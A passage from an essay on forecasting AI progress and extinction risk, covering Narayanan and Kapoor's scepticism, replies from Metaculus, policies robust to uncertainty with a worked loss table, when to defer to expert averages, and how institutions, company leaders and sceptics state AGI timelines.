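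Forecasts therefore rest on judgement, and informed people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not help. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. The second forecaster is wrong on only one event in a hundred, by less than a percentage point each time, so chance affects the scores far more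 than these errors do.

Much of that trillion comes from giving the two forecasters different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would affect both equally and cancel. By a rough calculation, about 80,000 questions would then be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Nobody has scored forecasters on hundreds of such rare events about AI, so the practical conclusion stands for now. But skill at judging small risks is detectable in principle, and a tournament could detect it much better by asking everyone many questions about unlikely events.

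The main reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Molly Hickman of Metaculus argues this in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and asks by how much. A reader commenting on their essay similarly objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

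Hickman's illustration unintentionally shows an advantage of giving forecasts as numbers. She imagines a sceptic who gives AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyberattack and, if it happened, would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had called the risks "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying".

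Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a number implied by a choice is still not a justification. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. For that reason they discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, not why they might underestimate it. Better forecasting would not settle whether they are right, because their view is about what governments owe their citizens. Their argument also doesn't cover decisions that restrict nobody, such as how many experts a government should hire.

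### Policies that suit many outcomes

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues argue that a government will benefit from technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They think strict safety rules aimed at the next few years make sense only if it arrives soon.

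An example with invented figures shows how much one still has to know. The table gives the total loss from each of three policies, including the cost of the policy itself, if AGI comes early and if it doesn't.

| Policy | Loss if AGI comes early | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Build the capacity to test AI | 65 | 5 |
| Crash programme | 50 | 40 |

If p is the chance of early AGI, the average losses are 100p for waiting, 5 + 60p for building testing capacity and 40 + 10p for the crash programme. Waiting is best if p is below 12.5%, and the crash programme is best if p is above 70%. Testing capacity is best anywhere in between, so ministers can choose it without deciding whether p is 20% or 60%. With policies of this kind, ministers have less need for precise forecasts, but they still need a rough one, because waiting would be best if they were sure that p was 2%.

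The losses in such a table are also open to dispute, and weighing only the worst case can justify almost any amount of spending on safety. Sarma and colleagues note that harm from doing too little is more vivid and easier to blame on someone than harm from doing too much, which tends to be spread out and delayed. Burdensome rules may favour large companies over new ones, for example, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

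Governments can wait for different kinds of evidence before adopting different policies. Sarma and colleagues want safety measures based on what models can demonstrably do, since a model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no one can buy it. Governments could wait to help workers until the effects on jobs are measurable, provided that they build the systems for delivering that help beforehand.

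### When to defer to the average expert

Someone with no special knowledge of AI will usually do better by adopting the average expert's forecast than by trusting her own. How much weight she should give each depends on how large its errors tend to be. If the errors are independent and not biased in either direction, the best weights are in inverse proportion to their squares. Suppose a reader's own guesses about AGI dates would typically be off by 20 years and the experts' average by 10. Her guess should then get a weight of

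(1/20²) / (1/20² + 1/10²) = 20%

and the experts' average the other 80%. To give herself more than half the weight, she has to expect smaller errors than the experts' average.

Yudkowsky thinks people defer too much. One of his reasons is that progress depends on the people who know most, while an average reflects what typical researchers know. In the last months before the first nuclear chain reaction, Fermi could see exactly how to produce it, but most other physicists probably still thought it was decades away. Another reason is that people may partly be pretending to agree. Each student in the smoke-filled room took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong, although the others may only have been acting calm.

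He suggests a test for whether social pressure is behind a person's doubts. Someone who feels too unsure about AGI to act can imagine that everyone else gave the same odds they do and agreed on what to do. If acting would then feel easy, their hesitation does not come from uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, also published in 2017, Yudkowsky argues more generally against excessive modesty. He thinks experts can keep making a mistake when none of them would gain by correcting it, and that an outsider can sometimes recognize the mistake. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he had considered too tight before the bank changed course.

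These are good reasons not to treat a consensus as final, but an outsider can use them to excuse almost any opinion. People with bad ideas also believe that experts have the wrong incentives, and a few successes are weak evidence without a count of the times dissent failed. Cremer's interviewees, who each thought their own side was humbler, show how easily people make exceptions for themselves. A dissenter can guard against this by recording each time she disagrees with the experts and checking later who was right.

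Deferring also means choosing whom to defer to. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust trained forecasters over AI experts, partly because averaging AI researchers' answers cannot remove the bias from who joins the field. But in the 2022 tournament, AI specialists did better than superforecasters on the AI questions that have resolved. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence yet on how to weigh the two kinds of expertise for AGI. Until there is, combining them seems safer than relying on either alone, especially as the panel's experts and superforecasters now give similar median dates of 2050 and 2047.

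### How institutions, company leaders and sceptics state their doubts

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, presents three plausible courses for AI progress by 2030. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically. This is a fair summary of expert disagreement, but it rules out so little that no outcome could show it to be badly calibrated, and it leaves readers to guess how likely each course is. Sarma and colleagues report that the first edition needed two updates in late 2025 because AI advanced faster than an annual report could follow.

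The Forecasting Research Institute's panel assigns probabilities to an equally wide range of outcomes. On average, its experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, a level labelled "technology of the century" on the panel's ten-point scale. They give 24% to a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and 11% to a change comparable to the rise of humans, which leaves about 30% for something smaller. It may be hard to agree in 2040 on which description fits. Experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average expected level from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

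Company leaders more often give dates. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* collects several of their statements. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in June 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that it "will begin to happen in 2030". Only Legg gave a probability, and Hassabis's forecast would be hard to score because "begin" is vague.

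The paper suggests that such dates often reflect funding and competition, and that presenting AGI as both imminent and uncertain benefits the people promoting it. Company leaders do have these incentives. But academics and superforecasters have also moved their forecasts earlier in recent years, and investors' money explains that shift less easily.

Some well-known forecasters have recently moved their estimates later. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that AGI was still a decade away. People often cite Karpathy as a sceptic, but his date is earlier than 2039, the year by which the panel's median expert gives AGI only a one-in-four chance. Karpathy and the panel may define AGI differently.

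Sceptics can be just as vague as company leaders. In an essay on overconfidence from about 2022, Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, said that the discussion of AGI had "lost touch with reality", but didn't say how likely they thought AGI was by any date. They were more specific in 2024, when they agreed with Metaculus users, who gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed only because the question defined this by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought passing such exams meant little for policy.

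Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than before. One said a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said no system would score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. An interviewer could similarly ask optimists for the most impressive thing they are very confident AI will do within two years.
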